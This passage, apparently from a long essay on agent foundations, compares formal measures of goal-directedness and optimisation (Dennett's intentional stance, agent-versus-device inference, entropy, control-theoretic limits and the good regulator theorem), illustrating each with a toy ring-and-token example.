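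He then applies the test to the Game of Life, the deterministic grid world that Krakovna and Kumar used. In principle, a configuration of roughly ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer that copies itself, and a computer in Life could play chess. To predict its next move from the rule for single cells, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If we recognise it as a chess player, we can look for a good move instead. This prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break it, but it saves an enormous amount of work, even though the laws have no gaps and allow only one future.

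The test is less helpful with the ring. Listing the final cells for all eight starts takes 24 bits, three for each cell. "Always cell 4" takes three bits for the cell and a little more for the rule, and "three cells on from the start" is just as short. Both machines show real patterns, so compression alone does not make the seeker's pattern a goal. For a single run from cell 1, there is hardly anything to compress.

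Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. A faulty machine might bring the token to cell 4 from cells 1, 2, 3 and 5, move it three cells clockwise from cells 1, 4, 6 and 7, and leave it alone on cell 0. One observer calls it a bad seeker and another calls it a bad counter. Each correctly predicts the result from four of the eight starts, whereas random guessing would average one. They disagree about which runs are mistakes, and the table gives no reason to prefer either description. Dennett imagines two people who interpret a woman called Ella in rival ways and are about equally successful, although only one of them predicts her suicide. Even that success might not show that one interpretation is better, because the other may have predicted better elsewhere. He thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really had.

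### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An "agent" hypothesis specifies a goal and derives the outputs from it, allowing for some mistakes. Orseau and colleagues average over many hypotheses of each kind and give the two kinds equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives

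P(agent, given behaviour) = P(behaviour, given agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, given agent) + P(behaviour, given device)]

Within each kind, the prior can favour short descriptions, with each extra bit halving a hypothesis's probability. A falling stone is then classed as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's move-suggesting network seems to be an agent even without search, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights, though Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude it.

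Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle could respond to its last move and the cell in front of it, while under the agent hypotheses it was aiming for a particular balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of the minimum 36, the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple device would have been so unlikely to get there.

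When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The method assumes that the system is either a device or an agent, so this figure is only a comparison between the two. Both predicted the path worse than a uniform guess among the four directions would have.

Suppose first that an observer of the ring is considering only the seeker and the counter. Either machine would produce the run from cell 1 to cell 4 with probability 1, so if she thought there was a 20% chance that the machine was the seeker before watching that run, she should still think so afterwards. She could identify the machine from one run starting at cell 6, because the seeker and the counter move the token in opposite directions from there.

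Now let her consider a seeker for each of the eight cells and a counter for each of the planner's eight displacements, all equally likely. Every hypothesis gives a probability of 0.93 to the run it predicts and 0.01 to each of the seven others. After one run from cell 1 to cell 4, the two kinds are level:

seekers: (0.93 + 7 × 0.01) ÷ 8 = 0.125

counters: (0.93 + 7 × 0.01) ÷ 8 = 0.125

A single run from cell 6 would not separate them either, since a counter that moves two cells anticlockwise also ends on cell 4. It takes both runs together:

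seekers: (0.93² + 7 × 0.01²) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.1082

counters: (2 × 0.93 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.01²) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.0024

The probability that the machine is a seeker rises from 50% to about 98%. If it had gone from cell 6 to cell 1 instead, the probability would have fallen to about 2%.

These runs are evidence against the counters, but they do not rule out every mechanical description. "Clockwise on cells 0 to 3, anticlockwise on 5 to 7, rest on 4" is a device hypothesis that predicts everything the seeker does. Orseau and colleagues note that, with the simplest priors based on length, we can always redescribe an agent as a device, and the added length is limited to that of a program that works out what agents do. More runs won't distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same behaviour in every run. Their relative probability then depends on the priors and on the language in which we measure length.

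### The triviality objection

Someone who calls a system goal-directed because its behaviour maximises a utility function has said very little. Any behaviour, including the lectern's, maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) make this precise. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probabilities of its outputs after any series of inputs. They then pair the system with an imagined environment, which need not resemble the real one. This environment sends the inputs and registers, unseen by the system, whether a success has occurred. If the policy maximises the probability of at least one success, an observer may consistently attribute to the system the belief that it is in this environment and the desire for a success.

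Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, for instance if success is equally likely whatever the system does. The stronger result concerns policies that are the only best one for some environment. McGregor and colleagues show that these are exactly the deterministic policies. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible for ever. A policy that sometimes acts at random can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. (The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the full mathematics.)

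The counter has a goal in this sense, since we can describe it as believing that all is lost unless it moves the token exactly three cells. This sense of "goal" allows far too many goals in a deterministic world, although determinism had seemed to rule them out. McGregor and colleagues see their result as a challenge to methods, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, that try to recognise agents by their behaviour.

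The usual reply is to penalise complicated goals. The goal "do exactly what it did" takes as long to specify as a record of what the machine did, so it compresses nothing. Dennett discusses a similar trick in a note on his pictures. One could name a picture "F" and send only that letter, but a system that names every possible 900-dot picture needs names about 900 bits long. Similarly, a method of attributing goals has to work for more than one machine. On a ring of 1,000 cells, a table listing one of three moves for each cell takes about 1,585 bits, whereas naming a target takes about ten, plus a fixed amount to state the rule that the machine takes the shorter route.

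This reply removes the absurd goals, but someone still has to choose the penalties. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises slow computations. They worry that everything might then look like an agent, because the prior would penalise devices for every computation but wouldn't penalise agents for planning. To compensate, they suggest making the description of a goal count double. That may be sensible, but it is the observer's adjustment. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer will involve limits on what a system can remember or compute.

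They also show that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system depend on the goal the observer assumes it has. Suppose a system needs only one success. Its first step has a 90% chance of succeeding and taking it to place X, where action A would bring another success. If the step fails, it ends up in place Y, where only action B works. The system cannot tell the two places apart. It should choose B, because A works only in X, where it no longer needs a success. An observer who assumed that the system wanted a future success, whether or not the first step had succeeded, would conclude from this choice that it thought it was probably in Y, even though it should be 90% confident that it is in X.

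### Is agency relative to a frame?

Two papers from 2025 draw more radical conclusions. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments. They start from the premise that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires an arbitrary choice, and conclude that agency itself is relative to those choices.

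They give examples for each condition. A person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent when given one set of variables and no agent when given another. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. The seeker is adaptive only in the first sense, and the counter is adaptive in neither.

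The examples show that we have to make choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose a frame for its power to predict or explain, and some frames are better than others by that standard. Once we have chosen a frame, the system determines the answer. For example, if "adaptive" means that the moves depend on the token's cell, the counter isn't adaptive for any observer.

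The final step also needs more support, because a combination of relative properties needn't be relative. Whether a train is moving to the left depends on where you stand, and so does whether it is moving to the right, but it isn't doing both from any position. To show that a system's agency is relative, we need one reasonable frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it doesn't. Such frames are easy to find for a thermostat and much harder to find for a person. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

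Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measures partly on the premise that we can't say precisely enough what a goal is. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The ring has the same problem, since "reach cell 4" and "reach cell 4 within four moves" both fit all eight of the seeker's runs. But we can separate these two goals by holding the token still for five moves and then letting go. The seeker still carries on to cell 4, although the deadline has passed. A suitable test resolves many such ambiguities, but Dennett's rival patterns suggest that some may remain.

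Another premise is that we can't read goals from a system's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough data, this classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the networks don't encode their goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. They concede that the classifier may be the problem. The experiment also covers only raw weights and very simple tasks. Arghal and colleagues examined a network's activity while it was working and did recover a rough location for its goal.

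Dennett's case for objective goals depends on this variety, so it is odd to treat it as evidence against them. The order for 500 shares is a real pattern because many different movements would have placed it. If a thousand different sets of weights do the same job, we may be unable to identify that job by inspecting the weights, but we have more reason to describe the networks by what they do.

Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings, and they recommend simulations in which researchers watch how behaviour develops under different constraints. These simulations would fill in more rows of the table with real runs.

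### Why does the description work?

If a description predicts a system well, something about the system must explain its success. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this had to be a structure in the brain that matched the description, with beliefs written in a language of thought. Dennett replies in *Real Patterns* that order can also arise from many small causes. Natural selection has shaped birds' wings to fit the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird contains a statement of them. A system might likewise follow a good rule of thought without representing the rule anywhere.

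Dennett still expects the pattern to make a causal difference. He imagines a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it, and changing its colour would matter less than changing its meaning. We can test this by experiment. He also remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology, although many people see patterns in it.

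Replying this way means accepting most of the objection. An observer supplies the vocabulary of goals and needs it because of her limits, but it works because of how the system itself is organised. For the seeker, that means how its levers respond to each cell.

Counterfactuals also matter here. A record can be compressible without them, since the 900 dots are all actual, but a short description also covers cases outside the record. An observer who watches runs from cells 1 and 6 and says "it takes the token to cell 4" has also said what would happen from cell 3. Another machine might behave the same way on those two runs but stop on cell 3, and a record of the two runs alone would compress equally well for both machines. The methods depend on such cases too. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to inputs it may never receive, and Orseau and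 colleagues' agent hypotheses identify the best action by comparing it with actions the system did not take.

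## What does the comparison with entropy show?

Entropy rises when ice melts in a warm room or milk spreads through coffee. Physics textbooks often explain it as missing information. If that is right, an observer who knows everything should find no entropy, just as Baker's observer finds no optimisers. Physicists nevertheless treat entropy as a feature of the world, and some of their reasons may also apply to optimisation.

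The word covers several quantities. Boltzmann entropy belongs to a macrostate. It is the logarithm of the number of microstates in the macrostate, or of the volume they fill if states form a continuum. Gibbs entropy and Shannon entropy belong to a probability distribution. Gibbs used the formula in physics and Shannon used it in the theory of communication, but apart from the units it is the same:

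entropy = average of log₂ (1 ÷ probability of the state)

If every microstate in a macrostate is equally likely, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) point out in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that the formula doesn't apply to an individual state until someone specifies a distribution. For an observer who is certain of the microstate, its probability is 1 and the entropy is 0.

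Here is the entropy of the token's cell, in bits, before and after each machine runs:

| Machine | Every starting cell equally likely | Start known to be cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Counter | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Drifter | 3 → 3 | 0 → 1.8 |

The seeker sends eight cells to one, the counter sends no two cells to the same cell, and the drifter can send one cell to any of several. If the starting cell is known, the seeker and the counter again have equal entropy.

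But the 3 bits in the first column can measure how widely tokens are spread rather than anyone's ignorance. If eight seekers start on eight different cells, their tokens are evenly spread over the ring at first and later all rest on cell 4. An observer who knows where every token is can still calculate the spread from the share of tokens on each cell.

### Where do the three bits go?

The seeker's rule loses information, because a token resting on cell 4 could have started anywhere. A complete system in classical mechanics can't lose information this way, because the laws are reversible and two different complete states never lead to the same one. If eight equally likely states each move to a different new state, there are still eight equally likely states, and the entropy is still 3 bits. In the continuous version, Liouville's theorem, a region of possible states may stretch and fold over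 time, but it keeps its volume. Ebtekar and Hutter explain that the entropy of a distribution over exact states therefore never changes.

A real seeker must therefore leave a trace of where the token began. Suppose it has a notebook that is blank at the start and contains the starting cell at the end:

(token on cell 1, blank) → (token on cell 4, "1")

(token on cell 6, blank) → (token on cell 4, "6")

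The eight complete end states are all different. The token's entropy falls from 3 bits to 0, and the notebook's rises from 0 to 3. An ordinary machine has no notebook, but tiny differences in the motion of the molecules in its levers and the surrounding air would preserve the same information.

To use the notebook again, someone has to blank it. According to a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one unknown bit releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For three bits at 300 kelvin, the minimum is

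3 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × ln 2 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This would lift a one-gram token by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, and any real motor would use far more. The principle matters because it rules out lowering entropy in one place without raising it elsewhere. Touchette and Lloyd infer in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that a controller that begins with no information about a system can lower the system's entropy only if the entropy of the controller and its surroundings rises by at least as much.

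The minimum energy requirement comes from the variety of possible starting cells. If the token always starts on cell 1, the notebook always ends up containing "1", and a device that subtracts 1 can blank it without erasing anything unknown. The move from cell 1 to cell 4 still scores 3 bits of optimisation power, but those bits require no minimum amount of energy.

### Can a closed system optimise?

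*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a closed system that moves from a large basin of attraction to a small target set. If we measure size by volume in the space of complete states, no closed classical system meets this definition. By Liouville's theorem, the basin's volume stays constant as the states in it evolve. Since all of those states end up in the target set, the target set must be at least as large as the basin.

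The definition works if we count only some features of the system. "Token on cell 4" specifies one cell out of eight, but it covers eight complete states, one for each notebook entry. Similarly, a finished house is a very unusual arrangement of bricks, but the heat the builders gave off could be distributed in an enormous number of ways. One part of a closed system can contract while the whole does not, so we have to say which part we mean.

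Flint considers whether the universe as a whole optimises for maximum entropy, since it is heading there under the second law of thermodynamics. He concludes that it doesn't, or does so only extremely weakly, because nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already at or close to maximum entropy, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin.

He also grants that the second law will eventually undo all his examples. The sealed chamber with the house-builders will run out of power, and the house will decay until only a uniform gas remains. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether a system approaches its target within a stated time. *Defining optimization* makes a similar allowance for ergodic systems, in which optimisation can only be temporary because their trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space.

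### Does ignorance melt ice?

If the entropy of exact states never changes, the entropy that rises when ice melts must be that of a coarser description, one that uses macrostates. The region of possible exact states keeps its volume, but it stretches into thin threads that run through more and more macrostates. Anyone who records only macrostates can no longer distinguish it from a much larger region, so the rise in entropy seems to depend on what people record.

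The physicist E. T. Jaynes accepted this. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), he called entropy an anthropomorphic concept, because it depends on which macroscopic variables an experimenter chooses to measure and control. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), he imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart. A chemist who lets them mix sees no change and calculates no rise in entropy. A later chemist, who has discovered a substance that dissolves only one kind, could have used the same mixing to do work, about 1,700 joules for half a mole of each at 300 kelvin, so she calculates a rise. Each calculation is correct for the variables that the chemist making it can control.

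The philosopher David Albert objects in *Time and Chance* (2000) that our ignorance of where the molecules are can't help make milk dissolve in coffee. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had the same worry about ice. If macrostates reflect our uncertainty, we seem to be saying that ice cubes melt because we become less certain of their state.

Albert is right about causes, since the molecules collide in the same way whether or not anyone keeps track of them. But Jaynes can answer that ignorance explains only why we need probabilities to predict the melting. And once we have chosen the variables, the number of microstates in a macrostate is a matter of fact, as is the fraction of them that lead to more melting in the next minute. An observer who knows the exact state can calculate both figures, though she doesn't need them to predict what will happen.

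Some variables are also better than others. Ebtekar and Hutter rely on coarse descriptions that are Markovian: the present coarse state gives the probabilities of the next one, and earlier states add no information. The token's cell is such a description for the seeker. It isn't for a counter that always starts with three moves, because a token on cell 4 will stay there if it came through cells 1, 2 and 3 but will move on if it has only just started. Whether a description is Markovian depends on the machine, not on anyone's interests. Ebtekar and Hutter say that characterising which coarse descriptions are approximately Markovian remains an open problem.

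All three positions have counterparts for optimisation. Someone who follows Jaynes would say that the amount of optimisation depends on which outcomes we distinguish, how we rank them and which default distribution we use. If we record only whether the token is somewhere on the ring, the seeker achieves nothing. Someone who follows Albert would say that the levers, not our uncertainty, bring the token to cell 4. The third counterpart is that, given the cells, a ranking and a distribution of starts, how well the seeker does is a fact that a perfectly informed observer can calculate. These claims are compatible, and together they suggest that an observer with complete knowledge wouldn't need measures of optimisation to make predictions, though the measures wouldn't be false.

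### What entropy leaves out

Entropy does not depend on which outcomes are preferred. A machine that always moves the token to cell 0 lowers the entropy of its position by 3 bits, as the seeker does, even though cell 0 ranks worst. An increase in entropy can also be an improvement, as when a person deliberately stirs milk into her coffee. Similarly, suppose the token is certainly on cell 0, and a machine moves it to cell 3 or cell 5 with equal probability. The entropy rises from 0 bits to 1, but both outcomes are better than the start.

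One way to repair the analogy is to build the ordering into the macrostates. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* defines the macrostate of a configuration as the set of all configurations at least as good as it. The "work" that a process does is the fall in entropy from the starting macrostate to the final one. On the ring, seven cells are at least as good as cell 1 and only one is at least as good as cell 4, so the run from cell 1 takes

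log₂ 7 − log₂ 1 ≈ 2.8 bits of work

This is the gain that Altair's score gave for the same run, and it is again the same for both machines. These macrostates are nested, unlike those in physics, which don't overlap. Cell 4, for example, belongs to the set for cell 1 as well as to its own. According to the post, someone must specify the configurations, the probabilities and the objective before anyone can calculate the work, and optimisation has no measure independent of them.

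Yudkowsky remarks in *Measuring Optimization Power* that his figure calculates "the entropy of something". One possible interpretation uses the nested sets. If all eight cells are equally likely, optimisation power is the entropy of the whole ring minus the entropy of the set of cells at least as good as the outcome, which is 3 − 0 for cell 4. This calculation requires someone to rank the cells, a step that has no equivalent in physics.

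### Can complexity replace probability?

Another proposal in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* needs neither probabilities nor an ignorant observer. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of an object. A participant argued that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about them. The participant suggested that a system is objectively being optimised when the complexity of its state is falling, though the mathematics was still unfinished.

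Complexity does help with the observer who knows everything. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) presents the physicist Wojciech Zurek's definition of physical entropy, which adds the information an observer lacks to the complexity of the data she already has. If a thousand rings each have a token placed at random, the observer lacks 3,000 bits before she looks. Afterwards she lacks none, but her record of the positions almost certainly can't be compressed much below 3,000 bits, so the sum has hardly changed. If she finds every token on cell 1, a very short program can print the record, so the sum is much lower. On this definition, an observer can't remove entropy from the world just by learning about it.

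A program's length depends on the programming language, but for large physical systems the choice of language hardly matters. We can translate between two languages by adding an interpreter of fixed length. Ebtekar and Hutter find that even an absurdly large interpreter of 12 gibibytes, about 10¹¹ bits, would change a system's entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. When a ten-gram ice cube melts, its entropy rises by about 12 joules per kelvin, over ten trillion times as much.

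The choice of language matters a great deal on the ring, where the descriptions we are comparing are three bits long. We can design a language that gives any cell we like the shortest name. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, examine whether some languages are better choices than others. Ebtekar and Hutter hope that physics will restrict the choice, because the design of a microscopic computer can't contain much hidden data. There is also no general method for calculating the complexity. We may find shorter and shorter programs, but we can't always confirm that we have found the shortest.

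Determinism creates a less obvious problem, because it limits how much the complexity of a closed world's exact state can grow. A program that contains the exact starting state, the laws and a number of steps can print the exact final state. The complexity of the final state is therefore at most that of the starting state, plus the bits needed for the laws and the number of steps. If the laws are reversible, the same argument works backwards, so the complexity can't fall by more than that either. The number of steps adds few bits. Even the age of the universe in Planck times, the smallest natural unit of time, takes only about 200 bits to write. By this measure, melting an ice cube in a sealed box barely changes the complexity of the box's exact state, and a closed world can undergo very little optimisation.

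Ebtekar and Hutter avoid this by rounding positions and momenta to a fixed precision. The rounded motion is effectively random, which lets them show that complexity rarely falls noticeably. So the comparison between ice and water also depends on a coarse description, but no longer on anyone's beliefs. The complexity of one part of a system can still fall a lot if the complexity of other parts rises, as when a robot tidies a room.

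Complexity has no preference ordering either. Someone who replaces every book in a library with blank paper greatly reduces the library's complexity, and an author who fills the pages again increases it. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that, under certain circumstances, the extreme solutions to a problem are more likely to have low complexity. This gives some support to the idea that a simple state is a clue to optimisation. But the worst solution is also an extreme, so simplicity doesn't show whether the system was moving towards the best solution or the worst.

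### How much can a sensor help?

Entropy is more useful for explaining how the seeker differs from the counter. In control theory, the counter is an open-loop controller, because its moves don't depend on where the token is. The seeker and the planner are closed-loop controllers. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove a limit on how much a controller gains from its sensor.

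Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which may depend on X. H stands for entropy. The information in the sensor reading is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the system:

I = H(X) − H(X given C)

Let D be the largest fall in entropy that any single fixed action can produce, whatever the distribution of starting states. The proof then goes as follows:

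1. Suppose the reading has put the controller in state c. It now carries out one fixed action, so it is in the position of an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty. It can lower the entropy by at most D, so H(X′ given c) is at least H(X given c) − D.
2. If we average over all readings, H(X′ given C) is at least H(X given C) − D.
3. On average, knowing C can't increase uncertainty about X′. So H(X′) is at least H(X′ given C), and therefore at least H(X given C) − D.
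4. The total fall, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X given C) + D, which is I + D.

One bit of information can thus improve the reduction by at most one bit over what is possible without a sensor.

To apply this to the ring, suppose that the token is equally likely to start on any cell and that the controller can only turn the whole ring by some number of cells, as the planner in effect does. Every such action sends different cells to different cells, so D is 0:

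| What the controller senses | Information | Possible final cells | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | All eight | 0 bits |
| Whether the token is on cells 3 to 6 | 1 bit | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 bit |
| The exact cell | 3 bits | 4 | 3 bits |
| The exact cell, but with the planner's map reversed | 3 bits | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1 bit |

With the one-bit sensor, the controller leaves the token alone if it is on cells 3 to 6 and otherwise turns the ring by four cells. The last row shows that information limits the reduction in entropy but doesn't guarantee it. The planner with the reversed map wastes two of its three bits. The bit it does use doesn't help it reach its goal, since the token ends up, on average, as far from cell 4 as it started.

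The result also shows how the seeker differs from a marble in a bowl. If we tilt the ring so that a token slides down to cell 4 from anywhere, that single action lowers the entropy by 3 bits, so D is 3 and the controller needs no sensor. The information about the starting cell is lost to the surroundings as heat through friction. So a system can converge on a target either because it senses where it is or because it loses energy to its surroundings, and we can't tell which from the basin of attraction alone.

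In their earlier letter, Touchette and Lloyd distinguish learning about a system from controlling it. If an observer looks at the token, her uncertainty about its cell falls from 3 bits to 0, but anyone who didn't see it is as uncertain as before. If a machine moves the token to cell 4 from wherever it is, the uncertainty falls for everyone who knows how the machine works. This is a good reason not to treat the seeker's reduction in entropy as just a change in somebody's beliefs.

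Sensors are often noisy. With two cells and a sensor that reports the wrong one a tenth of the time, a controller can remove at most about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also study a controller that, like a thermostat, tries to cancel a deviation, which it does by subtracting its sensor's reading. Suppose the variance of the deviations is three times that of the sensor's errors. The sensor then supplies exactly 1 bit of information, but subtracting the full reading lowers the entropy by only 0.79 bits, because it adds the sensor's errors to the system. Subtracting three quarters of the reading lowers the entropy by the full 1 bit.

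A controller needs information just to keep some systems as they are. If small differences double at every step, as they can in a chaotic system, uncertainty grows by one bit per step, and the controller must gather at least that much information per step to stop it from growing.

The original bound does not depend on which final state is best, so a machine that always brought the token to cell 0 would count as a perfect controller. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions, which can penalise some outcomes more than others.

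### How can one bit unlock a thousand?

Wentworth once asked how many extra bits of optimisation a system could perform by observing one more bit. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) recounts the answer, which is that there is no limit. For example, a display might show any 1,000-bit message if the sender first sets a switch to match a hidden bit, and otherwise stay blank. A sender who knows the hidden bit can transmit 1,000 bits every time. One who has to guess succeeds half the time, and so transmits only about 500 bits on average. Observing the hidden bit therefore adds about 500 bits. If a long password replaces the switch, a sender who knows it can still send the whole message, but one who doesn't can transmit almost nothing.

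This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because the two results use different measures. Touchette and Lloyd hold the controller's purpose fixed, vary the starting state, and measure how much less varied the final state is. Wentworth measures how much the final state depends on the goal. If the display starts blank and the sender always wants the same message, the display's entropy is 0 before and after, however long the message is. The 1,000 bits measure how many messages the sender could have produced.

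On the ring, a planner that has no information about where the token is can't make the final cell depend on its goal, while one that reads the exact cell can send the token to any of the eight. By either measure, full sensing adds 3 bits. The measures differ when the start is known. If the token always begins on cell 1, its entropy is already zero and no machine can lower it. But a planner without a sensor can still send the token to whichever cell is its goal, which gives it 3 bits of control over the outcome.

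Wentworth's measure can therefore detect steering where entropy cannot, but it relies on different alternatives. We ask where the token would have ended up if the planner had stored a different goal, rather than if the token had started in another cell. This is close to what Flint calls retargetability.

The lock doesn't violate the physical limits either. In a reversible version built by dr s, the whole world is a string of bits, with regions for the action, the observation, the target and a supply of "fuel" bits whose values are known. Copying the message onto the target would destroy whatever was there, so the program has to swap the bits, and each comparison with the password uses up fuel. The target may become much more orderly, but the entropy of the whole string stays constant. The password has such a large effect because someone has already built the lock and supplied the fuel.

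### Goals as code lengths

Entropy lacks a preference ordering, and Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* supplies one by choosing a code in which good outcomes have short names. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability q gets a name about log₂ (1 ÷ q) bits long. Wentworth turns utilities into probabilities by using each utility as an exponent. With base 2, this gives

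q(outcome) = 2^utility ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of 2^utility over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The length of an outcome's name is then

log₂ (1 ÷ q) = log₂ Z − utility

Since Z is the same for every outcome, one more unit of utility always makes the name one bit shorter. The action with the highest expected utility therefore also has the shortest expected description.

On the ring, let utility again be 4 for cell 4 and one less for each step away. Z is then 16 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 45, and log₂ 45 is about 5.49. The name of cell 4 is 1.49 bits long and the name of cell 0 is 5.49. (Real names have whole numbers of bits, but a code for many outcomes at once can come close to these averages.)

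The average length is the entropy of the final cell plus a penalty for ending up on cells to which the code gives long names. Over all eight starts, the results are:

| Machine | Entropy of the final cell | Penalty | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 bits |
| Planner with the reversed map | 2 | 1.49 | 3.49 bits |
| Counter | 3 | 0.49 | 3.49 bits |
| Machine that always stops on cell 0 | 0 | 5.49 | 5.49 bits |

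Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the first machine from the last, but the penalty does. The penalty also cancels the advantage that the planner with the reversed map seemed to have over the counter.

This result is elegant, but it depends on an unusual use of probability. The code corresponds to a world in which the token ends on cell 4 with probability 16/45, but nobody has to believe that this is the actual probability. We usually shorten descriptions by fitting the model to the world, whereas here the model stays fixed and the agent changes the world to fit it. If the agent could also change the code, it could shorten the description without moving the token.

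The method also assumes that Z is finite and that the size of a unit of utility is meaningful. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that doubling every utility doubles the differences in bits, even though the preferences stay the same. The gap between the seeker and the counter would then grow from 2 bits to 4.

In the single run from cell 1, the seeker and the counter each end in a cell whose description is 1.49 bits long. This length depends only on the final cell and the code, so it doesn't require any uncertainty about the run. But to choose the action with the shortest expected description, an agent has to know what every available action would lead to, including the ones it won't take.

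## Does robust behaviour require an internal model?

On the ring, the robustness and agent-model accounts each count a system that the other excludes. The seeker brings the token to cell 4 from every cell, although it has no map and compares no options. The planner with the reversed map compares its options with a stored goal but usually misses that goal. The ring is a very easy environment, though, and several theorems seem to show that a system can't cope with harder ones unless it contains a model of them. If so, the two accounts may still agree about the most capable agents.

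### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby proved the oldest of these results in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, and they prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

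To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator responds to one state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. We could then shift a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Any remaining randomness in its responses doesn't affect the outcome, and the simplest regulator has none.

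On the ring, the state is the starting cell, the response is a displacement and the outcome is the final cell. The planner with the correct map and a machine that looks up the same displacements in a table are both simplest optimal regulators, because both use one displacement for each starting cell and always reach cell 4.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model", since a constant function qualifies. If the regulator can tilt the ring so that the token slides to cell 4 from anywhere, a machine that always tilts it is optimal and counts as a model of the ring, even though it does the same thing whatever the state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that results of this kind are no evidence that agents need internal models,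 because the definition also covers systems that don't use one. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though these are all unnecessarily complex. They still inferred that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, which doesn't follow from what they proved.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that the state and the response determine the outcome. This widens the theorem's scope but doesn't by itself give "model" a stronger meaning.

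### When does a regulator have to remember?

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out the further problem that the original proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly. When a regulator sees only evidence about the state, the simplest one that maximises expected utility behaves as if it first calculated the probability of each state and then chose a response, though it need not actually calculate those probabilities.

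To get a model that the regulator really stores, Wentworth supposes that information arrives in two stages. For example, a machine might see which cell the token is on before someone covers the ring, then learn the target and have to choose a first move (clockwise, anticlockwise or none). If the target is always cell 4, the machine only has to remember which of the three moves to make. If the target could be any cell, it has to remember exactly where the token is, because it should stay put only if the token is already on the target.

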